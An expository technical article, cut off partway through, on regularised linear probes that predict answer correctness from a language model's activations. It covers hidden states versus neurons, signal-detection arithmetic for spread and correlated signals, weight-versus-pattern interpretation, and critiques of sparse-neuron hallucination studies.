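# Regularised probes for reading answer correctness from a language model's distributed activations

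## Correctness labels, hidden states and probes

A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a language model's answer to a question is right, using only the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the question or writing the answer. Researchers train such probes because a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one, and activations often separate the two better than the text does. However, the evidence is spread thinly across thousands of activations, and a classifier with thousands of inputs and a few hundred labelled examples will fit chance patterns in those examples as well as the real signal. Regularisation reduces this overfitting, most commonly by penalising large weights.

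### Hidden states and neurons

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common tokenizer, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal-related features if "baseball" came before it. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately.

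Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the attention block, m⁽ⁱ⁾ the output of the feed-forward block, and r⁽⁰⁾ the token's initial vector. A hidden state, in the sense used here, is the value of this sum for one token at one layer. Its length is the same at every layer, and 4,096 is a common length for models of about seven billion parameters.

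A feed-forward block multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a new and usually longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. The neurons are the entries between the nonlinear function and the second matrix. They differ from the coordinates of the residual stream, so a result about "single neurons" may hold for one kind of object and not the other. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, the architecture treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions, and interpretability researchers call such axes a privileged basis. Nothing in the design privileges the residual coordinates. Every block reads from the stream and adds to it through a full matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream, build the opposite rotation into the matrices, and get a model with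 the same outputs but different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) conclude from this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a feature pointing in an arbitrary direction should contribute only about 1/√d of its size to any one of d coordinates, or 1/64 when there are 4,096 coordinates.

Trained models depart from this picture. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer. They found evidence against layer normalisation and rounding error as causes. The most likely cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales updates separately for each weight, but they did not prove this. A coordinate can thus stand out for reasons unrelated to meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that the sets of neurons sufficient to reproduce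 the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement were about a hundred times smaller than the equivalent sets of feed-forward output coordinates. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow grammatical task, so this result does not justify expecting to find correctness in a handful of neurons.

Papers often don't distinguish neurons from the coordinates of a hidden state. *Truth is Universal* (2024), a paper on detecting false statements, refers to the activation vector at a layer "with d neurons", although in this line of work the d numbers are mostly hidden-state coordinates.

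### The logistic probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the probe as a research tool. Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers to many layers of image-recognition networks and trained them without letting that training affect the networks. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into classes, the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Later layers cannot contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do, but they arrange it so that a linear classifier can use it more easily. Similarly, a successful linear probe on a language model shows that correctness is linearly readable at that layer. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in another form.

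For a yes-or-no label the probe is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one entry per feature, b is an offset, and w·h is the sum of each feature times its weight. The sigmoid converts the total, w·h + b, into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe scores an answer by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

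Training chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average over labelled examples of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Each example changes the weights in proportion to (y − p)h, so answers that the probe confidently classifies correctly have almost no influence, and those it confidently misclassifies have the most. The problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. The language model's own weights stay frozen.

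### Three targets

Papers on "truthfulness" in activations predict three different things, and their scores are not interchangeable.

The earliest of the three labels in this literature is whether the model will answer a question correctly, judged before it answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called this P(IK), the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were correct as the true value, so the label depends on both the question and the model. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, their largest model separated the questions it could answer from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They fine-tuned the entire 52-billion-parameter model together with the new output, so their classifier was not strictly a probe. They also credit Owain Evans with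 pointing out that a model can appear to know when it is guessing. If asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks integers at random would be right about three times in four.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, instead predicted whether a statement supplied to the model was true. They composed 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with a value from another row makes it false. They fed the sentences to a model one at a time and trained a small neural network on the hidden states. The labels depended on whether the sentences were factually true, not on the model's own answers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used the same kind of target, but with 5,918 ready-made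 question-answer pairs and the outputs of single attention heads instead of whole hidden states. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, still uses this approach. It attaches each option of a multiple-choice question to the question, reads the hidden state at the final token, and takes the option with the highest truth score as the prediction.

The remaining target is whether the model's answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer freely, compared each answer with the reference, and labelled it 1 if correct and 0 if not. They then trained linear probes at different tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7b-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question, before the model had generated any answer, reached an AUROC of 0.76. Probes reached 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.85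 at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut. On mathematics problems the gap was wider, with 0.72 at the end of the question and 0.92 at the answer tokens. A probe that reads only the question gives every answer sampled for that question the same score, right or wrong, because the hidden state before each answer is the same. This limits how well the probe can perform when a model's answers vary.

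The probe reads a hidden state after some text, whether the text is an answer the model has just given or a statement supplied from outside. Kadavath and colleagues note that in their setup the models had no way to distinguish tokens they had written from tokens supplied by a third party. But the two samples differ, because a model's own mistakes are by construction likely under that model, whereas a false statement made by swapping a table entry, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", may be one that the model would hardly ever produce.

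Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier for OPT-6.7b on both supplied statements and statements generated by the model. It averaged 71% accuracy on supplied statements from topics it had not seen in training, but only 60% at the same layer on 245 generated statements. Part of the drop came from a shifted threshold, since the classifiers called about 70% of the generated statements true, while human judges accepted 48.6%. Tuning the threshold on some of the generated statements raised accuracy to 66%, with a later layer now performing best. The generated statements were also less precise than the templated ones. For example, the judges marked as false a statement that Lima gets one hour of sunshine a day, which is true in winter. The drop therefore reflects both the switch to the model's own statements and messier data, but it is large enough that a good score on supplied statements cannot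 substitute for a score on the model's own answers.

### From questions to a score

A typical experiment starts with questions that have known answers. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question 32 times, with five worked examples in the prompt to set the format. Orgad and colleagues instead generated one answer per question, choosing the most probable token at every step.

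The next step is grading the answers, and its accuracy limits everything that follows. Teplica and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer as a substring, ignoring case. This rule is easy to apply, but it also accepts a reply that mentions the right name only to reject it. Orgad and colleagues used similar automatic rules for most datasets and excluded refusals.

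The experimenter then chooses a layer and a token, and saves one vector per answer, or one per question if the target is whether the model will answer correctly. Teplica and colleagues used the last layer at the last token of the question, while Orgad and colleagues tried all layers and found that middle to later ones usually worked best. Picking the best of many layers is a form of fitting, so the experimenter has to compare them on a validation set, separate from the test set used for the reported score.

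The data must also be split by question, with all answers to a question on the same side. If 32 sampled answers to one question share a hidden state at the end of the question, a random split of the answers puts identical vectors on both sides, and the probe can score well by recognising questions. Li and colleagues randomly split their 5,918 pairs, which came from only 817 questions, about seven pairs per question. Nearly every validation pair therefore shared its question with pairs in the training set, so the 83.3% accuracy of their best attention head is hard to read as performance on new questions.

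After fitting, the probe scores every held-out answer. AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher, with ties counting half. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing the majority class does not improve AUROC. If a model is right 80% of the time, a probe that always predicts "correct" has 80% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5. However, AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities are calibrated, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

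### Four thousand features and one thousand answers

Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 features and the experimenter has graded 1,000 answers, one per question, using 800 for training and 200 for testing. The probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers. To classify the training set perfectly, it must satisfy 800 conditions: w·h + b must be positive for each correct answer and negative for each incorrect one. If the 800 vectors are linearly independent, as measured activations nearly always are, the equations w·h + b = t have a solution for any choice of the 800 targets t. The probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels come from coin flips. The exact solutions for any one set of targets fill a space of 3,297 dimensions, and their predictions on the test answers can differ completely. Minimising cross-entropy alone does not determine a single probe, because doubling the weights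 of a perfect separator always lowers the loss, so the weights have no finite best value. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights gives the problem a definite solution.

Looking at features one at a time does not avoid the difficulty. A feature unrelated to correctness will still show a chance correlation with the label of around 1/√800, or 0.035. If all 4,096 features were pure noise and independent, about 200 of them would pass a conventional 5% significance test, and the largest correlation would be about 0.13. On a test set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so a difference of two or three points between two probes may be due to chance.

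Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features can overfit until its measurements are meaningless, and suggested using a random subset of features or averaging over them. Azaria and Mitchell checked for overfitting by shuffling their labels. Training accuracy was 86.4% with the real labels and 62.5% with the shuffled ones. They concluded that their network lacked the capacity to overfit the training data completely, but it had over a million weights and only about 5,000 training sentences, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. They also stopped training after five passes through the data, and early stopping restrains a classifier much as a penalty does.

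## Why many weak neurons together carry a signal that one does not

With thousands of features and only hundreds of labelled answers, an experimenter could simplify the probe by keeping only the best neuron. How much signal this loses depends on how the model spreads the signal over its neurons and how much noise those neurons share. Signal detection theory, which deals with telling overlapping distributions apart, can be used to calculate the loss exactly in an idealised case. The same formulas apply to feed-forward neurons and residual coordinates. They assume that the averages and the noise are known, so they describe what a linear probe could achieve with unlimited data. A probe whose weights are estimated from a few hundred answers will score lower.

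### The signal in one neuron

Take a neuron whose activation averages μ₁ when the model's answer is correct and μ₀ when it is wrong, with the same standard deviation σ in both cases. Its sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ.

Here σ measures the noise, which is all variation among answers with the same label, such as differences in topic or wording. When d′ is 0.1, the two averages are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, so the distributions overlap almost completely.

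To get from d′ to AUROC, draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random. If both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the difference between the two activations is also Gaussian, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and standard deviation √2·σ. The correct answer therefore has the higher activation with probability

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. A d′ of 0.1 gives an AUROC of 0.53, a d′ of 1 gives 0.76, and a d′ of 2 gives 0.92. A neuron that is less active for correct answers has a negative d′ and is just as useful, because the probe can give it a negative weight.

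The formula can be accurate even though real activations are not exactly Gaussian. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, recorded hidden states from three models of seven to eight billion parameters as they processed factual and hallucinated (fluent but false or unsupported) texts from three datasets. Along the line between the two class averages, d′ ranged from 1.2 to 1.6, for which the formula gives AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87. The measured AUROCs had the same range, even though statistical tests rejected a Gaussian shape in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The models did not generate these texts themselves, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a probe would do on the models' own answers.

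### Adding independent neurons

A linear probe combines the neurons into one score, w·h, and that score has a d′ of its own. Write Δμ for the list of gaps between class averages, one per neuron, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the noise, which holds each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The gap between the average scores is wᵀΔμ and the variance of the score is wᵀΣw, so

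d′(w)² = (wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

The weights that maximise this ratio are w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, known as Fisher's linear discriminant, or any positive multiple of them. Substituting them gives the best d′ that any linear readout can reach:

d′² = Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ.

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the log-odds that an answer is correct are a linear function of the activations with these weights. A logistic probe trained on enough data would then find the same direction.

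When the neurons' noise is uncorrelated, Σ is diagonal and the formula reduces to a sum, d′² = d′₁² + d′₂² + … . So 400 neurons with a d′ of 0.1 each have a combined d′² of 400 × 0.01 = 4, or a d′ of 2, and the AUROC rises from 0.53 for one neuron to 0.92 for all 400. Adding up N equal neurons multiplies the gap by N but the standard deviation by only √N, because independent fluctuations partly cancel.

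### Shared noise

Independence is a strong assumption for neurons in a language model. All the neurons of a layer compute their activations from the same hidden state, so an unusual topic can move many of them at once. Suppose that N neurons have the same individual d′, call it d₁, and that the noise of every pair has correlation ρ. Adding them up is then still the best linear readout, and it gives

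d′² = N d₁² / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With d₁ = 0.1, even a correlation of 0.01 changes the result drastically:

| Neurons | AUROC, independent noise | AUROC, noise correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1,600 | 0.998 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.76 |

As N grows, d′² approaches d₁²/ρ, which equals 1 in this example, so adding more neurons cannot raise the AUROC above 0.76. A correlation this small would be hard to detect in a single pair of neurons, because with 800 answers chance alone produces correlations of about 0.035.

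The ceiling comes from noise that follows the same pattern across neurons as the signal. Suppose instead that half of the 400 neurons are more active for correct answers and half are less active, while every pair still correlates at 0.01. The probe now subtracts the activity of one group from that of the other, which cancels the shared noise and returns the AUROC to 0.92.

Differences in d′ between neurons also raise the ceiling. If half of the 400 neurons have a d′ of 0.05 and the other half 0.15, with all noise correlations again 0.01, adding them up still gives 0.74, but Fisher's weights give 0.83. They do this by giving the weaker neurons *negative* weights, a little under half the size of the stronger neurons' weights, even though every weaker neuron is more active for correct answers. The weaker neurons carry as much of the shared noise as the stronger ones but less of the signal, so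 subtracting them removes more noise than signal.

These formulas predict how well a probe should do on a random subset of neurons. If the noise is independent, a random k out of N neurons carry on average k/N of the total d′², and the probe keeps improving until it uses all N. If the noise is shared, as in the right-hand column of the table, performance levels off early. With 99 neurons the probe reaches half of the maximum d′², and with 300 it reaches an AUROC of 0.73, close to the limit of 0.76. Choosing the neurons with the highest individual scores should help most in small subsets, where each neuron matters more. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in medical question answering, where random subsets caught up with ranked ones at about 300 neurons.

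Their AUROC then fell as they added more neurons. An extra neuron cannot make an ideal linear readout worse, because the readout can always set that neuron's weight to zero. The fall probably came from errors in estimating the weights.

### Useful neurons that carry no signal

A neuron can help a probe even if its own d′ is exactly zero. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a minimal example with two measurement channels:

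x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = the same noise

Suppose neuron x₁ carries the signal plus noise, and neuron x₂ carries only the same noise. The signal is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Alone, x₁ has a d′ of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.53, while x₂ has an AUROC of 0.5. But x₁ − x₂ equals the signal, so it classifies every answer correctly. An experimenter who scored each neuron individually would discard x₂ as useless and be left with an AUROC of 0.53.

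Their other two-channel example is less extreme. The class averages are +1.5 and −1.5 in x₁ and both 0 in x₂. The noise variance is 1.02 in x₁ and 0.15 in x₂, and the covariance is −0.30. In a simulated sample, x₁ alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the label and x₂ alone 0.04, while the best linear combination reached 0.92. Fisher's formula gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, even though x₂ carries no signal on its own.

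The hidden states in Lee and colleagues' study appear to show the same effect. Averaged over their nine combinations, the score along the line between the class averages had an AUROC of 0.834. Adding four directions from the rest of the space raised it to 0.891, even though the two classes have the same average along those directions. A linear probe can gain from such directions mainly by using them to cancel noise. An estimate of Fisher's discriminant over all dimensions reached 0.920, which corresponds to roughly twice the d′² of the line alone.

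Lee and colleagues also removed the direction between the two class averages. Detection fell to 0.499, which they read as evidence that a single component dominates the signal. But a linear probe has to fail this test, because once both classes have the same average, the cross-entropy on the training data is lowest when every weight is zero. Detection would collapse whether the other directions contributed nothing or, as here, cancelled a good deal of noise.

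### Weights and patterns

A large probe weight may therefore reflect the neuron's own signal, its usefulness for cancelling noise elsewhere, or both, so it does not show that the neuron is informative. The sign of the weight is equally unreliable, as the negative weights on the weaker neurons above show. In the example where x₂ contains only noise, Haufe and colleagues point out that two nonzero weights show only that at least one of the channels contains the signal. Nor does a small weight show that a neuron is uninformative, because the probe may get the same information from other neurons.

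Haufe and colleagues therefore separate a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal, from an *activation pattern*, which gives the strength and sign with which the extracted signal appears in each channel. For a probe with a single output, the pattern is

a ∝ Σₓ w,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations over all answers, correct and incorrect together. Entry by entry, this is the covariance between each neuron and the probe's score, so an experimenter can compute it in one pass through the data. In the example with weights in the ratio 1 to 2, the calculation for x₂ is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0. The pattern correctly shows no signal in x₂.

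For Fisher's discriminant, the pattern is the difference-of-means direction Δμ. Multiplying the weights Σ⁻¹Δμ by the noise covariance Σ gives Δμ, and using Σₓ instead changes only the length of the result. The pattern shows how each neuron's average differs between correct and incorrect answers, while the filter Σ⁻¹Δμ separates the answers best. Haufe and colleagues conclude that weights can be read as patterns only if the channels are uncorrelated. Standardising the activations, a usual step before fitting a probe, gives each neuron the same variance but does not remove the correlations.

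A pattern can mislead if the probe it comes from relies on something other than correctness. For example, if the probe detects long questions because the model tends to get them wrong, the pattern will show which neurons vary with question length.

### Why a trained model might spread the signal

The results so far are mathematical and hold for any numbers with the stated averages and covariances. They do not explain why a trained language model would have many weakly informative neurons. Some of that explanation is also mathematical, but most of it consists of hypotheses about training.

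The simplest possibility is that the signal lies along one direction that does not line up with any neuron. Suppose that a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates with equal and independent noise, and that the classes differ with a d′ of 2 along a single direction that has equally large components in all coordinates. Each coordinate then gets 1/64 of the gap, which gives it a d′ of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.51. An experimenter testing coordinates one by one would find 4,096 nearly useless features, although the model has one strong signal. Rotating the axes generally changes these individual scores but not the d′ of the best linear readout, so a signal can appear to be spread across many weak neurons only because of the choice of axes.

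This explanation fits the residual stream better than it fits feed-forward neurons, whose privileged basis encourages signals to align with single neurons during training. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested the extent of this alignment by training probes restricted to a few feed-forward neurons on over 100 properties of text, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many neurons each responded to many unrelated phrases, and the models represented specific phrases, such as "social security", through combinations of neurons. In middle layers, they found single neurons that seemed to be dedicated to broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. They caution that their methods cannot prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. Still, the results suggest that models spread some properties across more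 neurons than others.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposes a reason why models would mix unrelated properties in the same neurons. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, positive or negative. A model could therefore represent more properties than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. This causes interference, because an active property also registers slightly along the directions of others. If each property is rarely active, few are active on the same input, so there is little interference.

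Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks that had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, so an active property produces a false reading of 0.31 of its size along each neighbour. Along the other two directions the false reading is −0.81, which the network removes by setting negative outputs to zero. These networks are far simpler than language models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

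If a layer represents more properties than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several of them, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives from the pigeonhole principle. But finding neurons that respond to unrelated things (polysemanticity) does not show that a layer represents more properties than it has neurons. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. For example, training may stop at a good but untidy solution, or use one neuron for two properties that tend to occur together. A calculation may also require mixing. A network can approximate the product of x and y from the squares of x + y and x − y, and each of its neurons then responds to both inputs, although there are only two properties to represent. The post does not demonstrate these alternatives in real models, and it still describes superposition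 as the probable cause of a substantial fraction of cases.

The theory also applies less directly to correctness than to other properties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep-learning theory, concludes that rare properties are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Correctness is frequent, since every answer can be judged for it and many models are right about half the time or more. If models stored it as a single property, we would expect it to have a fairly clean direction. The signal could still be spread across many neurons if the probe adds up many rarer signals, such as familiarity with a particular person or subject, but this is a conjecture.

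The remaining explanation is redundancy: many neurons carry overlapping information. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined a method that selects a small set of neurons to predict hallucination. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had correlations with other features above 0.7 in absolute value. At a noise correlation of 0.7, adding a second neuron with the same signal raises d′² by only 18%, whereas adding an independent one would double it. Such neurons can largely replace each other, so the selection of a neuron does not show that it is uniquely informative.

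Redundancy also explains the subset results of Vankadaru and colleagues better than an evenly spread signal with independent noise would. One of their models has 14,336 neurons per layer. If the signal were spread evenly and the noise were independent, a random 300 of those neurons would hold about 2% of the layer's d′². For a layer that could reach an AUROC of 0.80, such a subset would reach only about 0.55.

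## How well single neurons and small sets of neurons predict correctness

If many neurons in a layer carry overlapping information, a probe should not need all of them. Researchers test this by restricting a probe to k neurons and recording how its score changes as k grows. Some studies report that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to predict wrong answers, and others that almost any set of a few hundred works equally well. These findings are mostly compatible, because choosing neurons carefully helps a lot when k is ten and very little when k is several hundred. The studies disagree mainly about whether the selected neurons are special.

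### Searching for the best k neurons

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues set out a general method for finding neurons that respond to properties of text, such as its language. The method uses k-sparse probes, which are logistic probes with at most k nonzero weights. Trying every set of neurons is impractical, since a layer of 14,336 neurons contains about 103 million pairs and 5 × 10¹⁸ sets of five. They therefore began by keeping only the neurons whose average activation differed most between classes. For small k, an exact optimisation algorithm could then find the best set among these. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained on the rest, and repeated until only k remained.

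They also described how such a search can mislead. A search for the smallest sufficient set skips any neuron that duplicates one already chosen, so finding all the relevant neurons requires removing the chosen ones and searching again. When one neuron predicts poorly and several together predict well, this may be because the property has parts. For example, neurons for different sports can jointly identify athletes although no neuron responds to athletes in general.

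A neuron's score also depends on the negative examples. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. The rest was section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score much. Similarly, if most of the wrong answers in a dataset concern one subject, a neuron that responds to that subject will appear to predict correctness.

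### Ranked and random neurons in medical question answering

Vankadaru and colleagues compared ranked and random neurons in four models, each of which answered about 21,000 medical questions from four datasets. Three models had extra medical training, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a general-purpose model. Two datasets contain multiple-choice exam questions, and the other two contain questions about biomedical research.

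For each model, they used the layer whose probe scored highest and recorded its neurons' activations just before the model answered. They ranked the neurons by individual AUROC, whether higher activation went with right or wrong answers. They then trained logistic probes with an L2 penalty on the top k neurons and on random sets of k. They also trained a probe with an L1 penalty, which selects neurons by setting the weights of the others to zero. The table gives the AUROCs. Its last column, calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers, gives the AUROC of a score based only on which dataset a question comes from.

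| Model | Ranked neurons | 500 random neurons | L1 probe (neurons kept) | Full layer | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.804 (3,806) | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.800 (1,619) | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.766 (1,767) | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.854 (3,046) | 0.815 | 0.67 |

Ranked neurons predicted correctness better than random ones mainly when fewer than about 50 were used, and the two gave similar scores by about 300. Scores peaked between 300 and 750 neurons and then declined. In all four models, 500 random neurons did better than the full layer of 11,008 or 14,336 neurons.

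Vankadaru and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation but do not say whether they ranked the neurons separately within each training fold. If they ranked them on all the answers, the test answers influenced the selection. The effect would be small with this much data, since the best of 14,336 pure-noise neurons would reach an AUROC of only about 0.52. It would also favour the ranked neurons, so it cannot explain why the randomly chosen ones catch up.

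They do not report tuning the L2 penalty for the full layer either. In the larger models, a full-layer probe has nearly as many weights as there are training answers, so it can overfit if the penalty is too weak. The L1 probe started from the same neurons and beat the full-layer probe in every model. The decline beyond 750 neurons therefore reflects how they fitted the probe more than the information in the layer.

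The mixture of datasets is a larger problem. Meditron got 74% of the questions wrong in one exam dataset but only 5% in one research dataset. Recognising the dataset alone gives an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, within 0.03 of the best probes. Within a single exam dataset, the probes reached AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.58 for these two models, compared with 0.65 and 0.71 for BioMistral and 0.78 and 0.85 for Llama-3.1.

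For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the comparison between ranked and random neurons may therefore mostly measure how many neurons a probe needs to recognise a type of question. Many neurons are likely to carry that information. The Llama-3.1 result is better evidence about correctness, although it also comes from the pooled data.

The mixture of datasets may also explain why some single neurons in this study were surprisingly strong. The best neuron in each model had a d′ between 0.92 and 1.28, for which the Gaussian formula gives an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.82. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, this value exceeds the best probe's score, so the activations of their best neurons cannot be close to two Gaussians of equal width. A neuron whose activation differs sharply between datasets would produce this pattern.

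Which neurons rank highest depends on details that hardly affect the probe's score. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a second factor. Vankadaru and colleagues measured neurons by the gate alone and by their contribution to the feed-forward block's output. Probes trained on the two measures differed by less than 0.006 in AUROC, but shared only one to four of their top 50 neurons. The top neurons also changed between the end of the prompt and the start of the answer, where on average at most about three of the 50 were the same.

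### Rankings from a separate dataset

Ranking neurons on one dataset and testing them on another can keep the test answers from influencing which neurons are chosen. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) did this with three general-purpose models of seven to eight billion parameters. They ranked neurons from all layers using 8,000 short factual prompts per model, then used the selected neurons for TriviaQA and for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes still learned their weights from labelled answers in each new dataset, so the experiment tests whether the choice of neurons carries over, not whether a trained probe does.

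They measured activations at the last token of the prompt and gave each neuron the score

R = |δ̄(wrong) − δ̄(correct)| · ‖w‖.

Here δ is the neuron's activation minus the input to its gate, the bar denotes an average over answers, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when its activation is 1. The score is large for neurons whose output differs a lot between right and wrong answers. Unlike d′, it does not divide by the noise, so a neuron with large but noisy output can rank above one with smaller but more consistent output.

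With about 4,000 neurons, selecting the highest-ranked ones worked no better than choosing at random. On the data used for ranking, with separate folds for ranking and testing, the selected neurons reached AUROCs of 0.825 for Mistral, 0.738 for Qwen and 0.753 for Llama. Random sets of the same size averaged 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768. One likely reason is that ranking neurons one at a time ignores overlap between them, so the top scorers can include many near-duplicates, while a random set is more varied.

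The lowest-ranked neurons scored only 0.51 to 0.52, so not every set of 4,000 neurons predicts correctness well. However, Derogar Odolou and colleagues did not rescale the activations before fitting the linear probes. A neuron with a very small output then needs a very large weight to affect the prediction, and the L2 penalty discourages large weights. The low-scoring neurons may therefore still carry information about correctness.

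Selecting neurons helped with smaller sets. For sizes from 4 to 256, researchers compared the selected neurons with 250 random sets drawn from the same layers in the same proportions, so that the selected neurons couldn't do better just by coming from better layers. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size and in every model, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, the advantage lasted up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, and never appeared for Qwen.

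On TriviaQA the best scores came from 256 neurons in two models and 512 in the third, much as in the medical study. Sixteen selected neurons were enough to outperform a linear probe on the last layer's whole hidden state, which scored 0.72 to 0.76. That probe is a weak baseline, because the last layer is often not the best one and all the linear probes used the same untuned penalty. The result shows that a small set can compete with a carelessly fitted dense probe, but not how it would compare with a well-tuned one.

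### The L1 penalty and H-Neurons

The case for small sets rests mainly on Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They searched all the feed-forward neurons in six models for a few that predict hallucination, and made the selection with an L1 penalty. This adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

An L1 penalty adds λε to the loss when a weight moves from zero to a small value ε. The move lowers the total loss only if the cross-entropy falls by more than λ per unit of weight. Most features don't meet this condition, so their weights stay at exactly zero. An L2 penalty adds λε², which is negligible when ε is small, so nearly every feature gets some weight.

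Gao and colleagues asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly every time. This removes lucky guesses, but also every question on which the model wavers. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to find the tokens that contain the actual answer, so that phrases like "The answer is" would not dilute the signal. For each neuron j and token they then calculated

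contributionⱼ = ‖zⱼ wⱼ‖ / ‖m‖,

where zⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼ is now the vector of its output weights, and m is the output of the whole feed-forward block. The ratio measures the size of a neuron's effect relative to that of the block, and discards its sign. They averaged it over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens of the response.

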